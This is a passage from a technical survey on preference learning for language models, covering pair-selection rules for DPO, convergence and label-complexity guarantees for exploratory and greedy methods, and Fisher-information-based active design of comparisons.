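For real language models, Shi and colleagues replace the equal weights with a base distribution that favours plausible responses. They justify this by showing that a policy falls short of the best policy by at most the average error over pairs with one response from each policy, so errors on responses that neither policy writes do little harm. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also finds that good responses should get more weight, because when they appear often, the gradient is stronger and learning is faster.

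Two of the practical rules then resemble the tilted half of a mixed sampler. For policy-versus-reference selection, the match with DPO-Mix-P is exact if the base distribution is proportional to (π · π_ref)^β. Multiplying this by (π/π_ref)^β gives π^(2β), and dividing by the same factor gives π_ref^(2β). Sampling at a temperature of 2β raises each probability to the power 1/(2β), which gives π and π_ref, the two policies the rule draws from.

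Best-versus-worst selection only approximately matches the tilted half of DPO-Mix-R. Shi and colleagues treat the best of several candidates as a draw from the policy tilted towards high reward, and the worst as a draw from the policy tilted towards low reward. However, the selection depends only on how the candidates rank by reward, so doubling every reward would leave the choice unchanged but make the exponential tilt much stronger.

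The proof needs both halves of the mixture, but neither practical rule includes the untilted half. With equal base weights, the tilted half alone would be 54% more likely to draw a pair with a gap of 1 than an even pair, which is twice the increase needed to cancel the slope. When Shi and colleagues tested the halves separately in simulations with twenty responses, the tilted half mattered more but did not give a stable advantage on its own.

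The quadratic bound therefore does not apply to policy-versus-reference or best-versus-worst selection, but it suggests why contrast between the two responses might help only up to a point.

The practical sampler that Shi and colleagues propose still uses two kinds of pairs. In some, both responses come from the current policy π. In the others, one response comes from a distribution proportional to π^(3/2) · π_ref^(−1/2) and the other from one proportional to π^(1/2) · π_ref^(1/2).

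### PILAF

Feng and colleagues derive almost the same sampler from a different starting point. The DPO loss measures how well the policy predicts labels, but training is meant to raise the true objective J, which is the average true reward minus the KL penalty. The direction that reduces the loss fastest may not be the one that raises J fastest, so they look for a selection rule that makes the two directions agree.

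Their theoretical version, T-PILAF, defines two variants of the current policy using the implicit reward r_θ:

π⁺ ∝ π · exp(r_θ) = π^(1+β) · π_ref^(−β)

π⁻ ∝ π · exp(−r_θ) = π^(1−β) · π_ref^β.

The first variant moves further from the reference policy, and the second moves back towards it. For each prompt, T-PILAF draws either both responses from the current policy or one from each variant. The probability of using the variants depends on two normalising constants that take a lot of computation for a language model.

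The practical version, PILAF, sets both constants to 1, so it uses each kind of pair half the time. Feng and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because exp(r_θ) stays close to 1 if β is small. That is true early in training, but the approximation can get worse as training succeeds, because at the best policy the implicit reward gaps equal the true gaps for any β. In the example with responses A to D, where β is 1, the exact rule would use the two variants 71% of the time.

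A language model writes one token at a time, so PILAF also applies the tilt token by token. At each position, the current policy and the reference policy assign every possible next token a score, called a logit. If these scores are h and h_ref, PILAF samples the next token from

π⁺: softmax( (1 + β) h − β h_ref )

π⁻: softmax( (1 − β) h + β h_ref ).

With β at 0.1, a token with a logit of 2 under the current policy and 1 under the reference policy gets a logit of 2.1 under π⁺ and 1.9 under π⁻. Tilting each token separately differs slightly from tilting whole responses, because the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, rescales them at every position. Generating a tilted response requires running both the current and reference policies, so PILAF needs on average 1.5 times the generation compute of two ordinary draws.

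In these formulas, three of the rules differ in how far one response's logits move from the current policy's toward the reference policy's. At β = 0.1, PILAF's π⁻ moves a tenth of the way, Shi and colleagues' practical sampler moves halfway, and policy-versus-reference selection moves all the way. The first two rules also move the other response's logits the same distance in the opposite direction, while policy-versus-reference selection samples that response from the current policy.

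The main theorem about T-PILAF compares two gradients. The gradient of the true objective is

∇J = (1/2β) · average of δ(y₁, y₂) · [ ∇r_θ(y₁) − ∇r_θ(y₂) ],

where both responses come from the current policy. The gradient of the loss has the same form, but with the difference between two sigmoids in place of δ, and with the average taken over the selected pairs. T-PILAF selects pairs in proportion to their probability under the current policy divided by the slope of the sigmoid at their implicit gap. The slope cancels as before, and the result is

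∇L = −(β/Z) · ∇J + T₂,

where Z is a positive constant. To first order, reducing the loss therefore moves the policy in the direction that raises the true objective fastest. Feng and colleagues also derive a statistical result about how precisely a given number of labels determines the policy's parameters.

The gradient theorem applies to any policy with smoothly adjustable parameters, including a neural network, and does not require a table of responses. But it only describes the direction of a single step and does not bound the number of steps needed to converge.

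The remainder T₂ is at most a constant times the average squared error. It should be small near the best policy, but it can be large when the implicit rewards are still very inaccurate. The constant is proportional to 1 + e^(2R), where R is the largest reward in absolute value. This factor is about 8 for R = 1 and about 22,000 for R = 5. The theorem therefore guarantees very little for large rewards, although the true remainder may be far below the bound.

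In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for the loss itself and warn that large rewards or a poor fit can slow training or make it diverge. They trained a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters at reward scales of 0.4, 1 and 4. As their analysis predicted, online DPO fell further behind RLHF with a separate reward model as the scale increased.

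They also show that choosing better pairs can't make up for a policy model that is too limited. If the model can't represent the optimal policy, RLHF with an accurate reward model still finds the best policy the model can represent. In one constructed case, online DPO with the PILAF sampler ends at a worse policy, no better than ordinary DPO's, even with unlimited data.

### From exact gradients to real labels

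In real training, each gradient is an estimate from a limited number of noisy labels. Shi and colleagues model this by adding random noise of scale s to the gradient. If s is below 1/576, both mixed samplers reach a typical error of at most 14s after about log₂(1/s) steps. For example, with s = 0.001, the typical error is at most 0.014 after nine steps.

This result is much weaker than the one for exact gradients. The bound in the proof halves at each step until it reaches the noise level, so the proof establishes linear convergence. The bound for uniform selection without noise also takes nine steps to fall below 0.014.

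The noise condition is also hard to meet. For comparison, estimating a single preference probability near one half with a standard error of 1/576 takes about 83,000 labels. The theorem for DPO-Mix-P also requires a filter that randomly discards some of the tilted pairs with an implicit gap above 1. It discards 85% of those with a gap of 3. The filter is needed because noise can make the implicit gaps too large, which would give those pairs too much weight.

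Shi and colleagues have no corresponding theorem for uniform selection with noisy gradients. They suspect that it could become unstable, because noise may push the implicit gaps into the flat part of the sigmoid, but they leave a lower bound as an open problem. The mixed samplers kept an advantage in their simulations with noise, which is evidence for a difference on small problems, but there is no proof that the gap between linear and quadratic convergence persists with noisy gradients.

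*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies DPO with both responses drawn from the current policy. It measures convergence in labels and rounds of data collection instead of gradient steps. In each round, the algorithm collects a new batch and fits the policy to it completely. If the batches are large enough, each round multiplies the error by a constant less than 1, until the error reaches a limit set by the batch size. Still larger batches can make that constant as small as desired.

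The slow linear convergence in Shi and colleagues' theorem comes from taking only one gradient step per set of pairs. A system that collects thousands of labels and then takes many steps can correct the uneven slopes during optimisation, without changing its selection rule. The theorem is therefore more relevant to fully online training than to training in large rounds.

Studying a short list of responses also leaves out the problem of exploration. Uniform selection covers every response in the table, so the learner never has to discover a good answer that the current policy rarely writes. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest describing responses by a modest number of features, so that comparing a few sufficiently varied responses could determine the rewards of all the others. They have not extended their convergence theorems to that case.

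All these convergence results assume the Bradley-Terry model. If annotators on the whole prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of rewards can produce those preferences, so the error δ has no meaning. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* studies such cases mainly for identity preference optimisation, a relative of DPO that does not rely on Bradley-Terry. It gives examples where the choice of sampling distribution can move the best response to any rank except last, even though the responses have a consistent order. If the preferences form a cycle and each round relies heavily on responses from the latest policy, large updates can make the policy oscillate indefinitely instead of converging. The paper finds similar behaviour for DPO.

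## How many labels each rule needs in theory

The convergence results do not cover exploration, the main subject of the theory of label efficiency. The question is whether a learner should seek out responses it is uncertain about, or whether ordinary sampling will produce the good ones soon enough.

Sample complexity is the number of labels needed to find a policy within ε of the best one on the KL-penalised objective. Regret is the total shortfall from the best policy over T rounds, usually with one label per round. If regret grows as √T, the average shortfall is about 1/√T, so reaching ε takes about 1/ε² labels. If regret grows as log T, it takes about 1/ε. For ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 labels against 100, but each figure must also be multiplied by a factor that can be far larger than the 100-fold difference between them.

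### When the best response is rare

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) argue for deliberate exploration in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, using an example with only two possible responses. Online DPO draws both responses of each pair from the current policy, which starts as the reference policy. If the reference policy almost never produces the better response, nearly every pair consists of the worse response twice. Those labels carry no information, so training on them does not change the policy.

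This failure is worse when β is small. At β = 0.01, one extra unit of reward multiplies a response's relative probability by e^100, so the best policy generates the better response almost every time, even if the reference policy generates it only once in a million samples.

Xie and colleagues prove that for any β below about 0.087, there is a reference policy for which online DPO fails in this way. With constant probability, every policy online DPO produces during the first ½ · e^(1/(8β)) rounds falls short by at least 1/8. That is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01 but only six at β = 0.05, so the result matters mainly for very weak KL penalties.

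### A second policy chosen for its uncertainty

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, give the two responses different jobs. The reward in their model is a weighted sum of d features, and their algorithm, online iterative GSHF, repeats three steps:

1. Fit the reward weights to all comparisons so far, and set the first policy to the best policy for those weights under the KL penalty.
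2. Choose a second policy, the "enhancer", whose average features differ from the first policy's in the directions that past comparisons have covered least.
3. For each prompt in the batch, draw one response from each policy and ask for a label.

Step 2 needs a measure of how well the data cover a direction. For a feature difference z, the uncertainty is proportional to

√( zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z ), where Σ = λI + the sum of zᵢzᵢᵀ over past pairs.

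Here zᵢ is the feature difference of past pair i, λ is a small constant, and each batch has one prompt. Suppose the features are accuracy and warmth, λ is 1, and 99 past pairs differed by one unit of accuracy and one differed by one unit of warmth. The uncertainty is then 1/√100 = 0.1 for accuracy and 1/√2 = 0.71 for warmth, so the enhancer should differ from the first policy in warmth. A KL limit keeps the enhancer from producing nonsense, because the further a candidate policy is from the first one, the more uncertainty is needed to justify it.

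The enhancer's responses are allowed to be poor because the analysis counts only the first policy's shortfall. This suits training, where showing an annotator a bad response is no worse than showing a good one.

Even this algorithm does not always need uncertainty. If the learner starts with offline comparisons that cover the best policy and the reference policy well, Xiong and colleagues use the reference policy as the second policy, so the algorithm becomes policy-versus-reference selection.

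According to *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025), the algorithm needs about d²/ε² labels. With 100 features and ε = 0.1, that is a million labels, ignoring constants. Step 2 also takes a lot of computation, because it searches over whole policies and has to start again every round. Wu and colleagues found a closely related enhancer too difficult to implement even with six possible responses, and replaced it with a tournament among sampled responses. Xiong and colleagues' own practical version takes the second response from variants of the first policy.

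The maximum-variance rule also favors uncertain comparisons, but it does not have this guarantee because it chooses only among candidates that the current policy has generated. Sampling sixteen candidates instead of two raises the chance of including a response with probability 1/1,000 from 0.2% to 1.6%. This increase of about eight times helps little if a response is exponentially rare.

### XPO and its optimism bonus

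Xie and colleagues put the exploration into the training loss instead. Their algorithm, XPO, draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, then sets the next policy to the minimiser of

the summed DPO loss + α · the sum of log π(ỹᵢ),

where ỹᵢ is the reference policy's response in round i and α sets the size of the bonus. The added term rewards a policy for giving those responses less probability, which leaves more for everything else.

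This is a form of optimism, the principle of acting on the most favourable view that the data allow. An optimistic learner either turns out to be right and earns a high reward, or turns out to be wrong and learns something. The link to the bonus comes from the formula for the best policy, which rearranges to

β log π*(y) = β log π_ref(y) + r(y) − V, where V = β log Z.

V is the highest value any policy can reach on the KL-penalised objective. Lowering log π on the reference policy's responses therefore favours reward estimates with a large V, under which some responses are much better than the reference policy's.

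In the example with responses A to D, suppose the three reward models fit the labels equally well. With β = 1, V is 1.23 if B scores 3, as in Model 1, and 0.42 if B scores 0, as in Model 2. XPO's bonus favours Model 1, so the next policy generates B 59% of the time, compared with 26% for the policy based on mean scores. If B is poor, the new labels comparing it with other responses will soon show this.

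XPO's guarantee depends on a quantity called coverability. This is the smallest factor C for which some single distribution gives every response at least 1/C of the probability that any candidate policy gives it. With four responses, an even spread achieves C = 4 at worst. In the two-response problem above, C is at most 2 however rarely the reference policy writes the better response. XPO needs about

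e^(4R) · C · log|Π| / ε²

labels, where R is the range of the rewards and |Π| is the number of candidate policies, leaving out factors that grow only polynomially in R or logarithmically in the number of labels. There is no e^(1/β), which is the advantage over online DPO.

Two of the remaining factors, e^(4R) and C, could be very large. e^(4R) is 55 for R = 1 and about 163,000 for R = 3. Xie and colleagues regard exponential dependence on the reward range as intrinsic to Bradley-Terry feedback, and find it in all earlier guarantees of this kind. The general bound on C for a language model is the number of possible responses, which is too large to be useful. C can be much smaller if the candidate policies resemble one another, but nobody has measured it for a real model.

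XPO takes little compute to run, since it adds one term to the DPO loss and needs no ensemble. However, the proof assumes that training finds the exact minimiser of a non-convex loss, and gradient descent may stop at a worse solution. Xie and colleagues expect the optimisation to get harder as β approaches zero, where the guarantee is most valuable. The prescribed α also depends on C and R, so it needs tuning in practice.

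### Optimism with the wrong pairs

An exploration bonus doesn't help if the comparisons don't test what the learner is optimistic about. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* proves this for two kinds of optimistic algorithm.

VPO adds a similar bonus but draws both responses from the current policy. Consider three responses with rewards 1, 0 and 0, which the reference policy writes equally often. The first pair misses the good response with probability 4/9. If it does, no label rules out an estimate that rates the two bad responses far above the good one. VPO's bonus can favor such an estimate because it measures optimism against a fixed calibration policy, which in this example mostly writes the good response. The learner then writes the bad responses almost exclusively, so nearly all its new labels compare them with each other and provide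 no information about the good one. With probability at least 16%, VPO falls short by at least 1/2 for ½ · e^(r_max/β) rounds, where r_max is the largest reward the learner's model allows. That is about 11,000 rounds for r_max = 1 and β = 0.1.

In this example, the reference policy produces the best response a third of the time, so the problem comes from combining optimism with the wrong rule for choosing pairs.

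XPO avoids that problem by always including a response from the reference policy, but the paper gives a counterexample to this rule too. One response has reward 0, and the reference policy produces it almost always. The other two have rewards r_max and r_max − 2, and the reference policy produces each with probability 1/κ. Nearly every comparison pairs one of these good responses with the bad one, and the good one wins, so the learner cannot tell which good response is better. With probability at least 1/64, this lasts for the smaller of κ and ½ · e^(r_max) rounds. The theorem guarantees only that the shortfall is at least 0.01, but while this lasts the learner splits its responses evenly between the two good ones, so its shortfall is about 1 when β is small.

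How serious this is depends on how bad the reference policy's responses are. With r_max = 10 and κ = 10,000, the stalemate can last 10,000 rounds, but the annotator would then prefer the better response to the reference policy's usual one more than 99.99% of the time. With r_max = 3, the bound is ten rounds.

To fix this, the paper pairs the current policy with the previous one and measures optimism relative to the latest policy instead of a fixed one. The opponent then improves as training improves the policy. The regret grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), so the method needs about 1/ε^(2+β) labels, or 1/ε^2.1 at β = 0.1. A badly matched reference policy multiplies the main term by only κ^β, which is about 2.5 for κ = 10,000 at the same β.

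No other factor in this bound is exponential. But the proof covers only a single prompt with a fixed list of responses, and the bound grows at least with the square of the list's length, so it is not useful for free text. The paper conjectures that removing the exponential factors unavoidably leads to a slower rate in T.

### Why a plain estimate can be enough

Wu and colleagues' greedy method uses the same pairs as XPO but has no bonus. Its regret is at most a constant times

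e^(1/β) · d · log(N · T / δ),

where N is the number of candidate reward functions, δ is the allowed probability of failure, and d now measures how many times a new pair can still surprise a learner who has seen the earlier ones. Regret therefore grows as log T, and reaching ε takes about 1/ε labels. Wu and colleagues prove the same growth without the Bradley-Terry assumption, for preferences that no set of rewards can describe. The target is then an equilibrium policy instead of a reward maximiser.

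In ordinary reinforcement learning, a learner that always chooses the option it currently estimates to be best can settle on a mediocre one and never try a better one. The KL penalty helps prevent this in online RLHF. The best policy for any reward function multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by e^(r(y)/β) and divides by Z, the average of e^(r(y)/β) under the reference policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, both the exponential and Z lie between 1 and e^(1/β), so the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) lies between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β). Whatever the true rewards are within that range, the reference policy writes each response at least e^(−1/β) times as often as the best policy does. One response in every pair comes from the reference policy, so the learner keeps collecting evidence about every response that the best policy often produces.

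The log T comes from a second effect of the penalty, which makes the objective curve smoothly around its maximum. Near that maximum, a small change in the policy lowers the objective very little. Wu and colleagues show that the shortfall from the maximum is at most 1/β times the average squared error in the rewards. For two responses with a true reward gap of 1, an even reference policy and β = 1, overestimating the gap by 0.2 lowers the objective by about 0.004, and overestimating it by 0.1 lowers it by about 0.001.

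Errors in the reward estimate shrink roughly as 1/√t. With the penalty, the shortfall in round t scales with the square of the error, so it shrinks as 1/t, and its sum over T rounds grows as log T. Without the penalty, the shortfall can be proportional to the error itself, and the sum can grow as √T.

The first effect also introduces the large factor, e^(1/β). The accuracy of the learner's rewards is known on the pairs it has sampled, but the shortfall depends on their accuracy under other policies. Using the ratio bound to convert one into the other introduces this factor. For rewards that span one unit, it is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. If they span R units, it becomes e^(R/β).

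At β = 0.1, all else being equal, a bound of 22,000/ε is lower than a bound of 1/ε² only when ε is below 1/22,000. For any realistic target, the 1/ε² bound is lower, even though it grows faster as ε shrinks.

Wu and colleagues leave open whether the factor is necessary. Xie and colleagues' argument suggests that some exponential factor is, since nothing in the reference policy or a plain estimate makes the learner likely to try a rare response it has never tested. But at β = 0.05 their lower bound guarantees only six rounds of failure, whereas e^(1/β) is 485 million, and the true requirement could be anywhere in between.

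Wu and colleagues' simulation does not narrow the range. It uses six possible responses, random prompts each described by five numbers, and β = 1. The greedy method's regret grew at almost the same rate as that of versions with an optimism bonus and ended slightly higher. This fits the theory, but the factor is only 2.7 at β = 1, so a large difference was unlikely.

A bonus might reduce regret when β is small. Zhao and colleagues give an optimistic algorithm whose regret also grows as log T, but with a factor of 1/β in place of e^(1/β), or 10 instead of 22,000 at β = 0.1. However, their algorithm receives a numerical reward for each response instead of a choice between two. They expect the result to extend to comparisons, which would combine log T regret with a mild dependence on β, but they do not prove it. To compute the bonus, the learner must also find how far any two reward functions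 that fit the data could disagree about a response, which is feasible for linear rewards but very difficult for a neural network.

### The lower bound for random prompts

In the lower bound of Das and colleagues, the example with one odd prompt among N, the "uniform learner" draws prompts at random and then picks two responses "of its choice". The bound therefore applies equally to a learner that picks the most uncertain pair for each random prompt, so it doesn't show that choosing pairs at random causes the failure.

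The proof represents each prompt's pair of responses by a two-dimensional feature difference. This difference is (1, 0) for N − 1 of the N prompts and (−1/2, √3/2) for the remaining prompt. The true weights are α(1/2, √3/2), so the first response is better by α/2 on every prompt. If a learner gets labels only for the other N − 1 prompts, and the first response wins every time, it estimates the weights as (α, 0). These weights give a gap of −α/2 on the remaining prompt, so the learner picks the wrong response there.

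Das and colleagues set α = 2 log(N − 1). With 10,000 prompts, the true gap is about 9.2, and the annotator errs once in 10,000 comparisons. After 100 labels, the learner has at least a 98% chance of getting the one odd prompt wrong. The shortfall on that prompt is 9.2.

The paper's own algorithm, APO, chooses the prompt and the pair together, picking the combination whose feature difference is most uncertain. In this example, it would reach the odd prompt by its second label, because one label on an ordinary prompt covers the direction that all the ordinary prompts share. In general, APO's shortfall shrinks as 1/√T.

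### Coverage that improves during training

The analyses so far measure how well the reference policy covers good responses and treat that coverage as fixed. Kim and colleagues study comparisons between two ordinary samples from the current policy and let coverage change during training. Training on each batch makes the policy generate good responses more often, so the next batch is more informative.

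Coverage here is the smallest C for which the features vary at most C times as much under the best policy as under the policy that supplies the pairs. In the worst case, a learner limited to pairs from the reference policy needs about C/ε² labels, where ε is now the error in the policy's parameters. On-policy DPO needs about R²/ε² or C · log(R/ε) labels, whichever is larger, where R bounds the size of those parameters. With C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, and leaving out constants, the learner limited to reference-policy pairs needs 100,000 labels and on-policy DPO needs about 4,000.

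This ε is stricter than the one in the earlier results. The shortfall on the KL-penalised objective is at most β times the square of the parameter error, so on-policy DPO needs about 1/shortfall labels once its coverage is good. On-policy DPO matches the growth rate of Wu and colleagues' greedy method by drawing both responses from the current policy, with no bonus.

Even with on-policy sampling, the first batch must contain at least about C labels, and C can be exponential in R. The proven batch size also includes a factor of 52e⁴, or about 2,800, even when the rewards are modest, so the theorem helps predict how the requirement grows but not how many labels to collect in practice. Under a further assumption about how coverage improves, Kim and colleagues find that the best schedule uses most labels in the first round, when coverage is poor, and in the last, when precision matters.

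Kim and colleagues also show that a well-designed fixed sampler could avoid the extra labels needed at the start. Before training, they compute a distribution over prompts and responses that minimizes the largest uncertainty about any response, known in experimental design as a G-optimal design. Half of the comparisons then come from this distribution and half from the current policy. Two rounds with a total of about dR²/ε² labels are enough, and this total does not depend on C. Xiong and colleagues' algorithm needs at least about d rounds, with a new enhancer in each.

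The difficulty now lies in the design, which requires a feature description of every possible response to every prompt. It may also require responses that no available policy would write. This may be manageable for a catalogue of products, but for free text it assumes that the problem of finding good responses is already solved.

### Counting only the top response

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, takes the response that the learned reward ranks highest and measures only how much worse it is than the true best response. Ordinary regret instead penalises a policy for every wrong probability. Kang still forms each pair by drawing two random responses from the current policy.

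By this measure, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long training runs. An offline learner with pairs from the reference policy needs only about log(1/ε) labels. The proof assumes that, for every candidate reward function, the best response beats all others by some minimum margin. A slightly wrong estimate then still leads to the right response and adds no regret. The chance of a larger error falls exponentially with the number of labels, so the expected regret sums to a finite total.

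The fixed limit can be very large because, for pairs, it includes a factor of e^(8B/β), where B is the largest absolute reward after centring. With B = 0.5, the factor is about 55 at β = 1 and about 2 × 10^17 at β = 0.1. Kang's result explains why greedy methods may identify the best response long before they get all the probabilities right, but it doesn't show that they do so quickly when the KL penalty is weak.

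The margin is a strong assumption for text. If "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." tie for best answer, there is no unique best response and the assumption fails. Problems that met it were also uncommon in Kang's simulation, which uses Wu and colleagues' set-up. The program generated random problems until it found one with a margin of at least 0.2 on all 20,000 prompts, which took 47 tries. On that problem, the top-ranked response was almost always the best one well before round 100, at β values of 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

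### Which assumptions decide

The guarantees differ in their multiplying factors as well as in how fast they grow. In the table, ε is the shortfall on the KL-penalised objective, and the rates omit logarithmic factors.

| Method | Pair compared | Growth in labels | Main multiplier | Hardest computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSHF | best estimate and most uncertain policy | 1/ε² | d² | search over policies every round |
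| XPO | current and reference policy, with bonus | 1/ε² | coverability, e^(4R) | exact minimum of a non-convex loss |
| Successive policies, with bonus | current and previous policy | 1/ε^(2+β) | powers of the number of responses | optimistic fit over all rewards |
| Greedy | current and reference policy | 1/ε | e^(1/β) | ordinary reward fit |
| On-policy DPO in rounds | two draws from the current policy | 1/ε | at least C labels in the first round | ordinary DPO fit |

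How much exploration can help depends mostly on the range of the rewards relative to β. If the range is about equal to β, the reference policy already gives every response a probability within a factor of about three of its probability under the optimal policy, so an exploration bonus can reduce the number of labels only slightly. If the range is ten or more times β, the proven upper bounds on the number of labels greedy methods need are enormous, and the case for exploration is strongest.

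Language models are usually trained in the second regime. Kim and colleagues give 0.01 to 0.1 as the typical range for β. In Feng and colleagues' fully online runs with β = 0.1, random drawing ended at a KL distance of 21.50, which means that the trained policy's responses were typically about two billion times as likely under that policy as under the reference policy. At this β, a policy that is optimal for rewards between 0 and 1 cannot exceed a distance of 10, so Wu and colleagues' assumption about the reward range does not fit that run.

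Yet the run reached those responses with no exploration bonus and far fewer than two billion labels. One reason is that successive policies moved there gradually, as in Kim and colleagues' analysis. The other is that a reward model generalises. It can score an accurate, well-organised answer highly without a label on that exact answer, provided it was trained on enough labelled answers that differ in accuracy and organisation.

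The worst cases for passive drawing rule out this kind of generalisation. In Xie and colleagues' example, the better response shares nothing with the one the learner keeps seeing, so evidence about one doesn't help with the other. Whether deliberate exploration saves labels therefore depends on whether good answers recombine things the current policy already does or require an idea it almost never produces. A change of tone probably requires only recombination, while an unusual step in a mathematical proof may require one of those rare ideas.

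## How much a single comparison teaches

A reward model generalises through features that answers share, such as accuracy or tone, so a label is useful to the extent that it shows how people weigh those features. Statisticians measure this with Fisher information, which has a simple form under the Bradley-Terry model.

### The information in one label

Suppose the reward is a weight w times a single feature, and the two responses differ by z on that feature. The reward gap is wz, and the first response wins with probability p = σ(wz). A small increase in w changes the log-probability of the annotator's choice at a rate of (1 − p)z if the first response wins and −pz if it loses. Fisher information is the average square of this rate:

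p · (1 − p)²z² + (1 − p) · p²z² = p(1 − p) · z².

The first factor, p(1 − p), is the variance of the label. The second, z², is the squared difference between the responses. With several features, z is a list of differences and z² becomes the matrix zzᵀ. Information from separate labels adds up, and the standard error of an estimated weight is roughly one over the square root of the total information.

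The variance of the label equals the slope of the sigmoid, so it falls from 0.25 at a reward gap of 0 to about 0.105 at a gap of 2 and about 0.018 at a gap of 4. For the same feature difference, one label on a tied pair gives as much information as about 2.4 labels at a gap of 2, or about 14 at a gap of 4. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, since we learn little from the result about how good either player is.

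A tie is not enough to make a comparison informative, though. The table shows four pairs whose responses differ in accuracy and warmth, each with a weight of 1. The last column multiplies the variance by the squared difference.

| First response compared with the second | Difference in accuracy, warmth | Reward gap | Label variance | Squared difference | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same | 0.1, −0.1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
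| More accurate, equally warm | 2, 0 | 2 | 0.105 | 4 | 0.42 |
| More accurate and warmer | 2, 2 | 4 | 0.018 | 8 | 0.14 |
| More accurate but colder | 2, −2 | 0 | 0.25 | 8 | 2 |

When two responses are near-duplicates, label variance is at its maximum, but their features barely differ, so the label provides almost no information. The most informative pair is similar in quality but different in content.

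However, labels on tied pairs contain no information about the overall size of the rewards, because multiplying both weights by ten, or by zero, would leave every tied pair tied. The size matters because, together with β, it determines how far the policy should move from the reference policy. If a single feature determines quality, any two responses that differ in that feature also differ in reward. The information then peaks at a reward gap of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time.

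Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, found a similar middle ground in simulations with 16 possible responses. They varied the losing responses from very poor to nearly as good as the winners. Comparisons at either extreme tested some differences between responses poorly and produced less accurate reward models.

### The same formula for a neural network

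Feng and colleagues prove a version of this result for any selection rule and any reward model with smoothly adjustable parameters. As the number of labels n grows, the error in the parameters approaches a normal distribution whose covariance is at most a constant times Σ⁻¹/n, where

Σ = average over the selected pairs of [ label variance · ggᵀ ], with g = ∇r(y₁) − ∇r(y₂).

The gradient ∇r(y) describes how the reward of y changes with each parameter, so it replaces the features. Two responses can look different to a reader and still be a poor pair to compare if changing any parameter would move both rewards by the same amount.

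The lemma assumes that some setting of the parameters reproduces the true reward exactly. It also applies only when there are many labels, so it is a weak guide at the start of training. Σ depends on the true rewards, so a practical rule has to use current estimates of them instead.

### Optimal design

Repeatedly choosing the most informative pair could produce many labels about the same weight. Optimal experimental design instead scores a whole set of measurements by its total information matrix. D-optimality maximises the determinant of that matrix, which shrinks the volume of the region of plausible weights. G-optimality, the criterion behind Kim and colleagues' fixed sampler, limits the largest uncertainty about any prediction.

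Suppose the labels so far contain 25 units of information about the weight of accuracy and 1 unit about the weight of warmth. If they contain nothing about how the two weights vary together, the determinant of the information matrix is 25 × 1 = 25. One more unit about accuracy would raise it to 26, while one more about warmth would raise it to 50, so under D-optimality the better choice is a pair that differs in warmth.

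Shen and colleagues applied D-optimality to reward models by treating the inputs to the network's last layer as the features. In each round they drew 500 prompts with ten stored responses each, which gives 22,500 possible pairs. They used each selection rule to pick between 125 and 1,000 pairs, labelled those pairs with an existing reward model, and trained a small network on all the labels so far. The responses came from three language models with two to eight billion parameters, and they tested on one dataset about helpfulness and one about harmlessness.

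Two of the eight rules compared in *Active Reward Modeling* use only one factor of the formula. One picks pairs where the predicted chance of choosing either response is close to 50%, and the other spreads out the feature differences and ignores that prediction. D-optimality, which uses both factors, produced more accurate rankings of test responses with the same number of labels, and its results varied less between runs. It also did better with small batches and frequent retraining. The summary for general readers in the version published in 2025 describes good examples as neither too obvious nor too subtle.

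The rules chose among pairs from all 500 prompts, so part of the gain may come from choosing better prompts. The experiment also tested the reward model's ability to rank responses and pick the best of 500, without training a policy on the result.

Having annotators compare answers to different prompts usually improved labelling efficiency further. Ordinary DPO can't use such labels directly because the term β log Z(x) cancels only if both responses answer the same prompt.

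### Wide intervals and unclear winners

In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue that D- and G-optimality suit preference learning poorly because both reduce uncertainty about reward gaps without considering whether the winner is already clear. Suppose the learner estimates the gap for one pair of responses at 3, give or take 1.5, and for another pair at 0.2, give or take 0.5. G-optimality concentrates on the first pair because its interval is wider. But that interval runs from 1.5 to 4.5, so the first response in the pair is almost certainly better. The second pair's interval includes zero, so its winner is still unclear.

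Their greedy algorithm picks the pair with the largest value of

half-width of the interval − |estimated gap|.

This is −1.5 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second, so the algorithm asks about the second.

Zhao and Jun also give an algorithm with a stronger guarantee:

1. Label a warm-up set chosen by G-optimality.
2. Allocate the next labels to reduce the largest uncertainty among pairs whose winner is still unclear.
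3. Refit the reward, drop every pair whose estimated gap exceeds a threshold, halve the threshold, and return to step 2 until no pairs remain.
4. Collect a fresh label for every comparison made in step 2, and fit the final reward to the fresh labels.

The last step doubles the number of labels from the main phase. It is included because the confidence intervals are valid only if the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the labels used in the fit. If no reward gap exceeds 4, the main term in the number of labels is within a factor of about 7 of a lower bound for any algorithm, ignoring logarithmic factors.

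The greedy algorithm can need far fewer labels than G-optimality. In one example, each of d pairs tests a separate feature, and all the gaps are 1 except for one small gap ε. G-optimality spreads its labels almost evenly and needs about d/ε² labels to identify every winner. The greedy algorithm needs about d + 1/ε², because it stops requesting labels for the easy pairs. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

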